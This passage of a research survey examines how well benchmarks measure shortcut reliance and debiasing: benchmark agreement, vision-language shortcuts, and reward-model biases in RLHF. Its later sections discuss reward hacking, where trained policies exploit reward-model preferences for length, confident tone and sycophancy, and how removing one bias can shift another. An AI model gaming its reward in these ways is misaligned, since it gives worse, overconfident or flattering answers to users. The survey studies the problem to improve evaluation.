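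### Biases that nobody has named

Held-out-bias testing covers only biases that someone has identified. ImageNet had been among the most studied datasets in machine learning for over a decade when Li and colleagues described its watermark bias. Nearly every model they tested relied on the watermark to some degree, including models trained on billions of other pictures. Earlier tests that held out texture or background would not have revealed this reliance.

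A list also goes out of date as a source of held-out biases. Once a bias and a test for it are published, later researchers know about the bias when they design their methods, even if they never tune on the test. HANS has been public since 2019, so researchers designing a mitigation in 2026 can hardly treat word overlap as an unknown bias.

Good results on held-out biases are therefore evidence about similar biases, and this evidence is stronger if the held-out biases differ in kind from the targeted one. Bad results are easier to interpret, because if the model clearly relies more on even one held-out bias after mitigation, the mitigation has not made it robust in general. This holds even if the list of held-out biases is incomplete.

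## Do different robustness benchmarks agree on which methods work?

To avoid relying on one challenge set, researchers usually test on several distributions. These datasets can differ in their task, the strength of the shortcut and the bias they target. But a method can do well on one dataset and badly on another, and researchers then have to decide what the conflict means.

Some papers still highlight results on a single benchmark. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, perturbs the inputs of a trained model and notes which predictions flip to find training examples that contradict a shortcut. The abstract reports that rebalancing the training data with these examples raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. It names no other dataset, so it doesn't show how far this gain predicts gains on other benchmarks.

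### First on Waterbirds, second worst on NICO++

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) studied this with SubpopBench, the test suite that Yang and colleagues built to compare methods and selection rules. They correlated the published worst-group accuracies of its methods between pairs of datasets. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two most popular image datasets in this literature, agreed only mildly. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of everyday objects, plants and animals in six contexts such as grass or water, were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, ranked first on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++.

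That conflict depends partly on the set-up. For these scores, Yang and colleagues gave the methods group labels and chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set. When they used no group labels for training or validation, DFR came first on both datasets.

Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is also very noisy. The dataset has 60 classes and six contexts, so its 17,483 test pictures average fewer than 50 per group. Three methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% with all three seeds, which suggests the worst group has only a few pictures. In a separate comparison, ordinary training scored 25% when the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy and 40% when they selected by worst-class accuracy, even though the first rule uses more information about the groups.

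The two datasets also pose different problems. Yang and colleagues list spurious correlation among the difficulties of Waterbirds, but for NICO++ they instead list rare classes, rare contexts and combinations missing from training. They found that rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those dominated by rare classes. It did not change worst-group accuracy where attributes were rare, and lowered it by 0.4 points where attributes were missing from training. A method like DFR can therefore succeed on one dataset and fail on the other without either result being wrong.

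### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements that a benchmark should meet before anyone uses it to rank mitigations:

- **Ordinary training fails.** Accuracy should differ between groups after ordinary training, since otherwise there is nothing to mitigate.
- **Methods are told apart.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Similar benchmarks agree.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

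They test the first two with standard deviations, across groups for an ordinary model and across methods for worst-group accuracy. The third needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task, which they measure with

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

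$X_{\text{WG}}$ and $Y_{\text{WG}}$ are the test inputs and correct labels of the worst group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained the ordinary way, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. $K$ is high if the worst group's correct labels are much more probable under the reweighted model than under the ordinary one. For a picture of a blond man, for example, the ordinary model might give "blond" a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted model 0.8. The natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, close to the $K$ of Waterbirds.

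A model can use an attribute only if it can detect it, and is more likely to do so if the real task is hard. The mutual information between the attribute and the label is a simpler measure than $K$, but it misses both factors because it depends only on how often the attribute and label occur together. In tests on altered copies of Waterbirds, adding noise to the backgrounds lowered $K$ and adding noise to the birds raised it, while mutual information stayed the same.

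For the third requirement, they plot the correlation between a benchmark's results and those of every other benchmark against the difference in $K$. The last column below shows how much the correlation drops per unit of difference, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Drop in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
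| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues accept the first seven, along with NICO++, whose $K$ is −0.47. ImageNetBG, which tests whether models rely on backgrounds, fails all three requirements. Animals vs. Plants and MNLI fail only the third.

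The researchers built Animals vs. Plants as a control. Its pictures come from Asia and Europe, and a classifier could not tell the continents apart, so the dataset has no usable shortcut. It still passes the first two requirements, so those requirements alone cannot show that a benchmark measures reliance on a shortcut. $K$ cannot show this either, because MetaShift, which counts as valid, has a slightly lower $K$ than the control.

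Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, is another check. The two have the same $K$, which is reassuring. But including both in the comparison gives each a near-duplicate to agree with, which may be why they tie for the highest score in the last column.

$K$ also mixes the effects of shortcuts and class imbalance, because reweighting by group helps rare classes as well as examples that contradict a shortcut. Blond people are a small minority in CelebA, so part of its very high $K$ may come from class imbalance.

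### Why MNLI fails

In this suite, the shortcut in MNLI is the link between negation words and contradiction, not the word overlap that HANS tests. MNLI passes the first two tests, since ordinary training does worse on some groups and the methods get clearly different scores. It fails the third because its agreement with other benchmarks is almost unrelated to how similar their $K$ values are. Bell and colleagues don't blame the dataset, which other researchers built to study language inference and which was later adopted as a robustness benchmark.

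The third test is weak evidence against MNLI, however, because $K$ depends on the model. The researchers used BERT for text and ResNet-50, an image network, for pictures. They say that $K$ values from the two networks cannot be compared, and they leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for that reason. Yet the third test compares MNLI's $K$ with those of the image datasets. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the suite, and one comparison cannot define a slope. The same problem weakens CivilComments' pass.

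### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Eight methods each came first on at least one of the study's eleven benchmarks. Four had consistently high worst-group accuracy across datasets: Group DRO, ReWeight, ReSample and CRT. ReWeight gives rare groups more weight, ReSample draws them more often, and CRT retrains the last layer on balanced data.

To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues advise calculating the dataset's $K$ and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one, and they also included Dollar Street, a set of household pictures from different world regions. The table compares the worst-group accuracy (in percent) from following this advice with that from always using the method with the best average, which is Group DRO over all benchmarks and ReSample over the valid ones.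 The last row is the unweighted average of the eight rows above it.

| New problem | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on the closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 | Colored MNIST |
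| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 | NICO++ |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 | |

Bell and colleagues report that the advice gives the best result, or ties for it, on five of the eight datasets. On average, though, it does half a point worse than always using ReSample, because it loses 7.7 points on MetaShift. MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs, but its closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST, which consists of colored digits and is 0.62 away in $K$. Most of the other differences are below 2 points, with three seeds per method, so this experiment can't show which rule is best.

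The advice also requires group labels, since $K$ can't be calculated without them. Someone who has labels could instead try the four reliable methods on their own data and compare worst-group accuracies. Calculating $K$ saves computation because it takes only two training runs, but it doesn't help with a bias that nobody has labeled.

The benchmark rankings depend on the same group labels. For each method, Bell and colleagues tried 16 hyperparameter settings, chose the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and trained it with three seeds. In Yang and colleagues' results, removing the group labels lowered ReWeight's score on Waterbirds from 86.9% to 71.9%, but DFR's only from 91.0% to 89.0%. The higher score for each method comes from selection on the test set, which explains some of the drop, but ReWeight clearly depends on the labels more than DFR does.

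Even with labels, worst-group validation can mislead. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, group-based validation scores consistently overestimated test performance, and in one CelebA experiment they led to the selection of a setting that was not the best on the test set. The study warns that after a long search, a model may be selected because it got two minority examples right by luck.

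### Nine test sets from one collection of questions

SubpopBench's datasets differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a method works on one but not another. Si and colleagues varied only the shortcut. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, has one training set of questions about pictures and nine test sets, each aimed at a different shortcut to the answer. The shortcuts rely on the question's first words, a keyword such as "banana", an object in the picture, or combinations of these.

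To build a test set, they group held-out questions by the cue, for example all questions with the keyword "grass". They then select the questions with rare answers from groups where some answers are much more common than others. A model that gives the usual answer for "grass" will get these questions wrong. Unlike in VQA-CP, the training data keep their natural distribution, so a method cannot exploit a known reversal of answer frequencies between training and test.

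The table shows percent accuracy on some of the test sets, averaged over four seeds. UpDn is the ordinary model. Learned-Mixin +H targets the question's first words, and its "whole question" version targets everything a model can guess without the picture. LXMERT has no mitigation but was pretrained on a large collection of pictures and text. The VQA-CP column comes from separately trained models.

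| Test set | UpDn | Learned-Mixin +H | Whole-question version | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 41.6 | 52.0 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| First words | 32.4 | 33.4 | 31.4 | 36.5 |
| Keyword | 45.1 | 44.0 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| First words and keyword | 55.3 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Object | 33.4 | 33.7 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
| Keyword and object | 54.3 | 51.1 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| Average of all nine | 46.8 | 45.9 | 46.5 | 53.7 |
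| In-distribution | 65.2 | 56.9 | 64.0 | 72.2 |

Learned-Mixin +H gains 10 points on VQA-CP, but on the nine test sets it gains slightly on three and loses on six. The whole-question version shows nearly the opposite pattern, with small gains where keywords matter and losses on the first-words and object sets. Their averages differ by only 0.7 points, so you couldn't tell from the average alone that the two methods help with different shortcuts.

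LXMERT scores almost 5 points below Learned-Mixin +H on VQA-CP but beats it on all nine of the other sets. This conflict is informative because VQA-CP is built in a way that rewards avoiding common answers. Another mitigation, LPF, has a setting that controls how much it reduces the influence of frequent training examples. A stronger setting raised its VQA-CP score from 52.1% to 55.7% but lowered its average on the nine sets from 45.0% to 43.3%. Ordinary UpDn averaged 46.8% on those nine sets.

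The nine sets do not provide independent evidence. For instance, 79% of the questions in the first-words set are also in the object set. All nine also consist of questions with rare answers, so a method that makes a model worse at rare answers in general will lower the model's scores on most of them.

### Are the biases in benchmarks like real ones?

Agreement between benchmarks would still mean little if all of them had the same unrealistic kind of bias. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that this is often the case. They describe a bias by two numbers. The magnitude of a feature $a$, such as a water background, measures how far it changes the distribution of labels $y$:

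$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\,P(y \mid a)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. With two equally common labels, a feature that occurs with one of them 95% of the time has a magnitude of 0.83, while a feature that does so 60% of the time has a magnitude of 0.02. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples with at least one feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

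With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 100% in the usual benchmarks, such as Waterbirds, where every bird stands in front of a background that predicts its type. Kuang and colleagues found lower prevalence in two real datasets. It was 8% for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 15% for race in COMPAS, which contains a commercial program's predictions of whether offenders will commit another crime. Most examples in these two datasets are neutral, meaning they neither fit the bias nor contradict it.

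Neutral examples cause problems for methods that detect bias by finding what is easy to learn. Learning from Failure, for example, gives less weight to the examples that its deliberately biased model gets right. If most examples are neutral, the biased model learns the real task from them, so the method gives too little weight to the examples that best teach the main model the task.

Kuang and colleagues tested this by giving colored digits three kinds of bias. The table shows percent accuracy on test pictures that contradict the bias.

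| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and in every example, as in benchmarks | 48.5 | 65.6 | +17.1 |
| Strong but rare | 85.2 | 58.0 | −27.2 |
| Weak and rare | 91.1 | 68.4 | −22.7 |

With no bias in the data, Learning from Failure lowered overall accuracy on digits from 94.1% to 70.2%. The researchers addressed this by shuffling patches of each picture when training the biased model, so that it could not recognize the digits. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but on a harder set of unbiased photographs the modified method still scored 57.3%, compared with 67.9% for ordinary training.

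Two real datasets, with one bias examined in each, are a small sample of real-world bias, and the experiment again uses planted biases. Kuang and colleagues' results on natural data are more favorable to existing methods. JTT lowered worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 76.4% to 73.0%, but raised it from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments and from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that a gain on a heavily biased benchmark doesn't show that a method is safe to use when the bias is weak or absent.

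### What an average hides

If we treat the first and last rows of the digit table as two benchmarks, ordinary training averages 69.8% and Learning from Failure 67.0%. Learning from Failure is 17 points better on the first benchmark and ordinary training is 23 points better on the second, but the averages alone make the methods look nearly equal.

The average also depends on which benchmarks are in the suite. With three benchmarks like the first and one like the last, Learning from Failure would have the higher average, 66.3% to 59.2%. If most published benchmarks have strong biases in every example, as Kuang and colleagues argue, averaging over them counts one kind of test several times.

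A large gain on one dataset can also dominate a method's average. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy averaged over 12 datasets, 66.2% compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. It beats ordinary training on only six of the twelve, though it loses by at most 2.6 points on the others. CheXpert accounts for 45% of its net gain.

### Failures inside a single test set

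Averaging can hide failures within one test set too. Across many models, accuracy on new data usually rises with in-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a test set with this pattern probably doesn't contain the kind of shift that would make a shortcut fail. They found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined. Some researchers instead take it as a sign that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice.

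Suppose the patients in a new hospital fall into two groups, one containing three quarters of them and the other containing the rest. Model A is right for 70% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller one, while model B is right for 75% and 50%. Model A has the higher overall accuracy, 75% compared with 69%, but model B is more accurate on the larger group.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for subsets of out-of-distribution test data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used an optimizer to choose a subset of fixed size that minimized the correlation between accuracy on the subset and in-distribution accuracy. On chest X-rays,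 the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered about half of CivilComments but only 6% of a set of sketches.

A search through thousands of examples will always find some subset with an unusual correlation, so the researchers chose the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlations on another. The results also held when the two groups used different types of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the chosen examples were not just the hardest ones.

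Wrong labels could still explain the negative correlation, because a better model will more often give the true answer and be marked wrong when the test label is incorrect. The chosen X-rays did differ in content, but only modestly, with a related group of lung-lining conditions in 68% of them compared with 61% overall. The finding shows that a model can have a good overall score and worse results on most of the test set, but whether a shortcut is the cause each time is less certain.

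### Many shortcuts in vision-language models

Newer benchmarks collect many shortcuts instead of one per dataset. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues started from 11,225 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to questions about pictures. They kept the errors that both GPT-4o and human reviewers attributed to a misleading cue, such as saying that someone walking with ski poles is skiing. They then generated pictures with and without each cue, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue than without it.

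All 15 models tested scored below random guessing (40.7%) on the 124 original questions, partly because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o got wrong. The scores on the generated pictures are a little fairer. The best model on those, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

The researchers also fine-tuned two open models on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested them on held-out cues. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

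| Training | Original questions with held-out cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Misleading pictures only | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Misleading and ordinary pictures | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The held-out results suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. But the most obvious answer was wrong in every training picture, so the model may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers, much as methods did on VQA-CP. That would also fit the 14-point loss on ordinary questions. The held-out test can't distinguish between the two explanations because it has only about 25 original questions, all selected in the same way.

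Fine-tuning on misleading pictures raises accuracy by 43.2 points on misleading questions and lowers it by 14.0 points on ordinary ones. The unweighted average of the two columns rises from 58.2% to 72.8%, but the fine-tuned model gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 24% of the questions are misleading. The 124 misleading cases came from a pool of 55,911 questions. The strict filters must have missed many others, but even a hundred times as many would fall just short of 24%.

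### One score or several

A single score for a suite measures performance on one mixture of distributions, in that suite's proportions. Choosing a default method by this score is reasonable when little is known about the data it will be used on, and in Bell and colleagues' test the best default did as well as the more careful rule. But a high score is weak evidence that a method reduces reliance on shortcuts, since a large gain on one shortcut can outweigh losses on several others.

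Separate scores for each benchmark support claims about particular shifts and require no extra training once the researchers have run the benchmarks. But they are hard to interpret, because twenty-two methods on ten datasets give 220 scores, and some will look impressive by chance. They also may not identify a best method overall. Bell and colleagues' filter reduces the number of benchmarks to consider, but it needs group labels and relies on agreement with other benchmarks, which could share the same flaw.

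Researchers don't need to decide how to weight the tests when one method wins on all of them. LXMERT beat UpDn on all nine of Si and colleagues' test sets, by 4 to 11 points, and in-distribution too, so any weighted average of these tests would favor it. When a method wins on some distributions and loses on others, researchers can report each change in performance from ordinary training and state how common each kind of data would have to be for the method to perform better overall. Readers who expect mostly weak biases can then reject a method that would suit heavily biased data.

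## Can a fixed test set show that a bias was removed from a reward model?

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, a reward model influences the data it is tested on. Researchers use it to train a language model, and that training changes the responses the reward model has to score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the two usual stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first train a reward model on human preferences to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. In GRPO, a common algorithm for the second stage, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

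A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting policy's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses have a quirk, and the reward model scores those responses 3 points higher than the rest. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the quirk by $e^6$, or about 400, so it appears in 80% of responses. A test set of 100 responses from the starting policy would contain about one example of the quirk.

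Reward models tend to prefer answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user even when the user is wrong (sycophancy). *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all three biases persist in strong recent reward models. A policy can exploit them to raise its score without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking.

### Removing a bias on fixed data

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ask what a test on fixed data can show about a mitigation for such a bias. They distinguish the audit distribution from the policy-induced distribution. The audit distribution consists of the prompts and responses on which researchers measure the bias, such as a benchmark of response pairs. The policy-induced distribution consists of the responses that a policy generates after training on the reward model.

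They measure a bias by linear reliance. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be measurable features of a response, such as its length. A linear regression on the audit data splits the reward into a part explained by the features and a remainder $e$ that is uncorrelated with them:

$$r = g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots + g_K\phi_K + e$$

The coefficient $g_i$ is the reward model's reliance on feature $i$. The simplest mitigation, a projection, subtracts that feature's term:

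$$r' = r - g_i\phi_i$$

Repeating the regression on the same data will now give a coefficient of exactly zero for feature $i$ and leave the other coefficients unchanged. The way the correction was calculated guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that the correction will work on other data.

The coefficient can differ on other data. Suppose the score rises by 2 points per 100 words among the short responses in the audit data but levels off for longer ones. The correction subtracts 2 points per 100 words at every length, so if the trained policy writes long responses, the corrected reward penalizes them for added length. In a simulation with a curved reward by Lamparth and colleagues, changing only the average value of the targeted feature in the audit data turned a correction that improved the policy into one that made it worse.

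### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a mitigation by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward (the actual quality of the responses) went up or down, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to quality once the other features are known.

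| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

There are five outcomes, counting neutral and harmful substitution as one. Contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for success because the responses improve overall even though another bias has shifted. The last column corresponds to bias substitution in supervised models, except that the change appears only after researchers train the policy.

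### Four starting policies with the same test results

The paper's main theorem is that no score calculated from the audit data can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Such scores include accuracy on preference pairs, win rates, correlations and any combination of them. The theorem holds even if the researchers know the true reward of every audit response.

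The proof uses an example with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, but the true reward is quality alone. In the audit data the features are unrelated, and the mitigation removes length from the reward model's sum. Everything a benchmark could measure is fixed, and only the starting policy varies.

Rewarding length also increases whatever goes with length in the policy's responses. If the starting policy's longer responses tend to be better, for example, a reward for length raises quality too, and removing it takes that benefit away. With normally distributed features of variance 1, removing length from the reward changes the averages of the other two features by

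$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two features in the starting policy's responses. The table uses a $\beta$ of 1.

| Starting policy | Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
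|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit results are identical in all four rows, so no benchmark score can predict which outcome will occur.

The definition counts any increase or decrease in a spurious feature as substitution, so it includes the fall in confidence in rows B and C, which most people would not call substitution. A study can therefore report "substitution" when the second bias has become weaker, so readers need to see the direction of the change. Counting decreases doesn't weaken the theorem, because changing the first correlation to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 and leaves the change in quality the same.

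The theorem also assumes that the audit data does not come from the starting policy. If the audit responses were sampled from that policy and $\beta$ is known, researchers can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what training would do. The estimate is poor when training favors rare responses, as with the 1% quirk above, because it then depends on a handful of examples.

Accuracy on preference pairs also fails to measure the scale of the reward, because it depends only on which response scores higher. Halving every score leaves accuracy unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling $\beta$. In the earlier example, this would reduce the quirk's frequency from 80% of responses to about 17%. Subtracting a bias term usually changes the scale of the reward too, so a mitigation can alter the policy in this way without changing benchmark accuracy.

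None of this shows how often mitigations fail. The theorem proves that four policies with different outcomes exist, but it doesn't prove that real policies resemble them. In practice, benchmark scores carry some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on preference data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model was used only to select among responses, and 0.61 when it was used to train a policy.

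### What would be enough

A second theorem shows that researchers can tell the outcomes apart if they also measure responses from both trained policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the changes in true reward and spurious features, which are exactly what the researchers would measure.

The test can still use a fixed set of prompts, as long as the trained policies write the responses. Best-of-N selection is an approximation that takes less compute. A policy writes N responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

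The theorem makes some technical assumptions, namely that rewards and features are bounded, no feature duplicates the others, and each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. Two other assumptions are much harder to meet in practice.

A fixed test set covers only the spurious features that researchers list in advance, and as with held-out biases, the list can leave some out. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested 17 candidate attributes on one widely used reward model. The reward model favored 10 that a language model judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

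They also have to know the true reward. Nobody knows it for open-ended answers, so they use a substitute, such as accuracy on factual questions or a judge's preferences, and the choice of substitute can determine the outcome.

Measured changes are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it is within the margin of error. A small study has a wide margin, so a change in another bias is more likely to fall within it and be counted as zero. Fixing a tolerance in advance would avoid rewarding imprecise measurements.

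### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with GRPO and a reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, and ran training with four random seeds for each $\lambda$ value of 0, 4 and 8.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. For each TriviaQA question, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was correct. The last row of the table shows how often a policy switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user questioned it, which is a measure of sycophancy. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

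| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
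| Correct answers given up | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The stronger penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The chance that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A study that checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have missed these changes and reported a success.

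Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that a policy trained to be brief drops its hedges because hedging takes words and reward models favor a confident tone. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Combining the published intervals gives a fall in TriviaQA accuracy of between about 3 and 27 points, and intervals based on four seeds tend to be too narrow. The experiment also can't rule out a change in sycophancy, which could be anything from a 6-point fall to a 10-point rise.

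The explanation is also less certain than the result. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. This would fit overcorrection with a small rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model relied more on confidence, or whether the penalized policies refused to answer more often. A placebo, such as an equally strong penalty on an irrelevant feature, would show whether any disruption of the reward has this effect.

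There is also a little evidence against the assumed mechanism. *reward-lens* (2026) tested whether a Skywork reward model prefers confident wording and found that it preferred the less confident version. The test used only two pairs of responses, so it doesn't refute the mechanism, but it is a reason to check it.

The classification also depends on the choice of true reward. The substitution is harmful if the true reward is TriviaQA accuracy, but would be neutral if it were MMLU accuracy.

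### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections for length bias on five reward models. One, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues published in 2025, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The other comes from *One Bias After Another*, which shares three researchers with Lamparth and colleagues' paper. This correction finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it.

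A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, before and after correction. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the curve correction looked very successful by the usual measure. The average size of the correlation between reward and length, over all prompts and responses together, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

A reward model is used only to compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose scores rise by 2 points per 100 words across the whole dataset, but by only 0.5 points among responses to the same prompt. The overall trend is steeper because some prompts attract answers that are both longer and better. Subtracting 2 points per 100 words removes the overall trend, but leaves a bias of 1.5 points per 100 words against longer responses to the same prompt.

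The table shows the correlation within prompts and how often a judge preferred the response picked after correction over the one picked before. This win rate is adjusted for length, and 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve | After direction removed | Win rate, curve (%) | Win rate, direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
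| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The curve correction reversed the bias in all three Skywork models. The average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of the responses picked by the Llama reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%. It changed accuracy by less than a percentage point for the other four reward models.

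A better measurement on fixed data would have revealed part of this problem, since the 64 responses to each prompt were a fixed set. The reversal is therefore more an argument against pooling prompts than against fixed test sets. The win rates are stronger evidence for the paper's main claim, because even the correlation within prompts does not predict them. Removing the direction brought the Llama reward model's correlation close to zero, but its choices got worse, with a win rate of 46.2%. The curve correction gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest reversed bias in the table, but its choices got slightly better.

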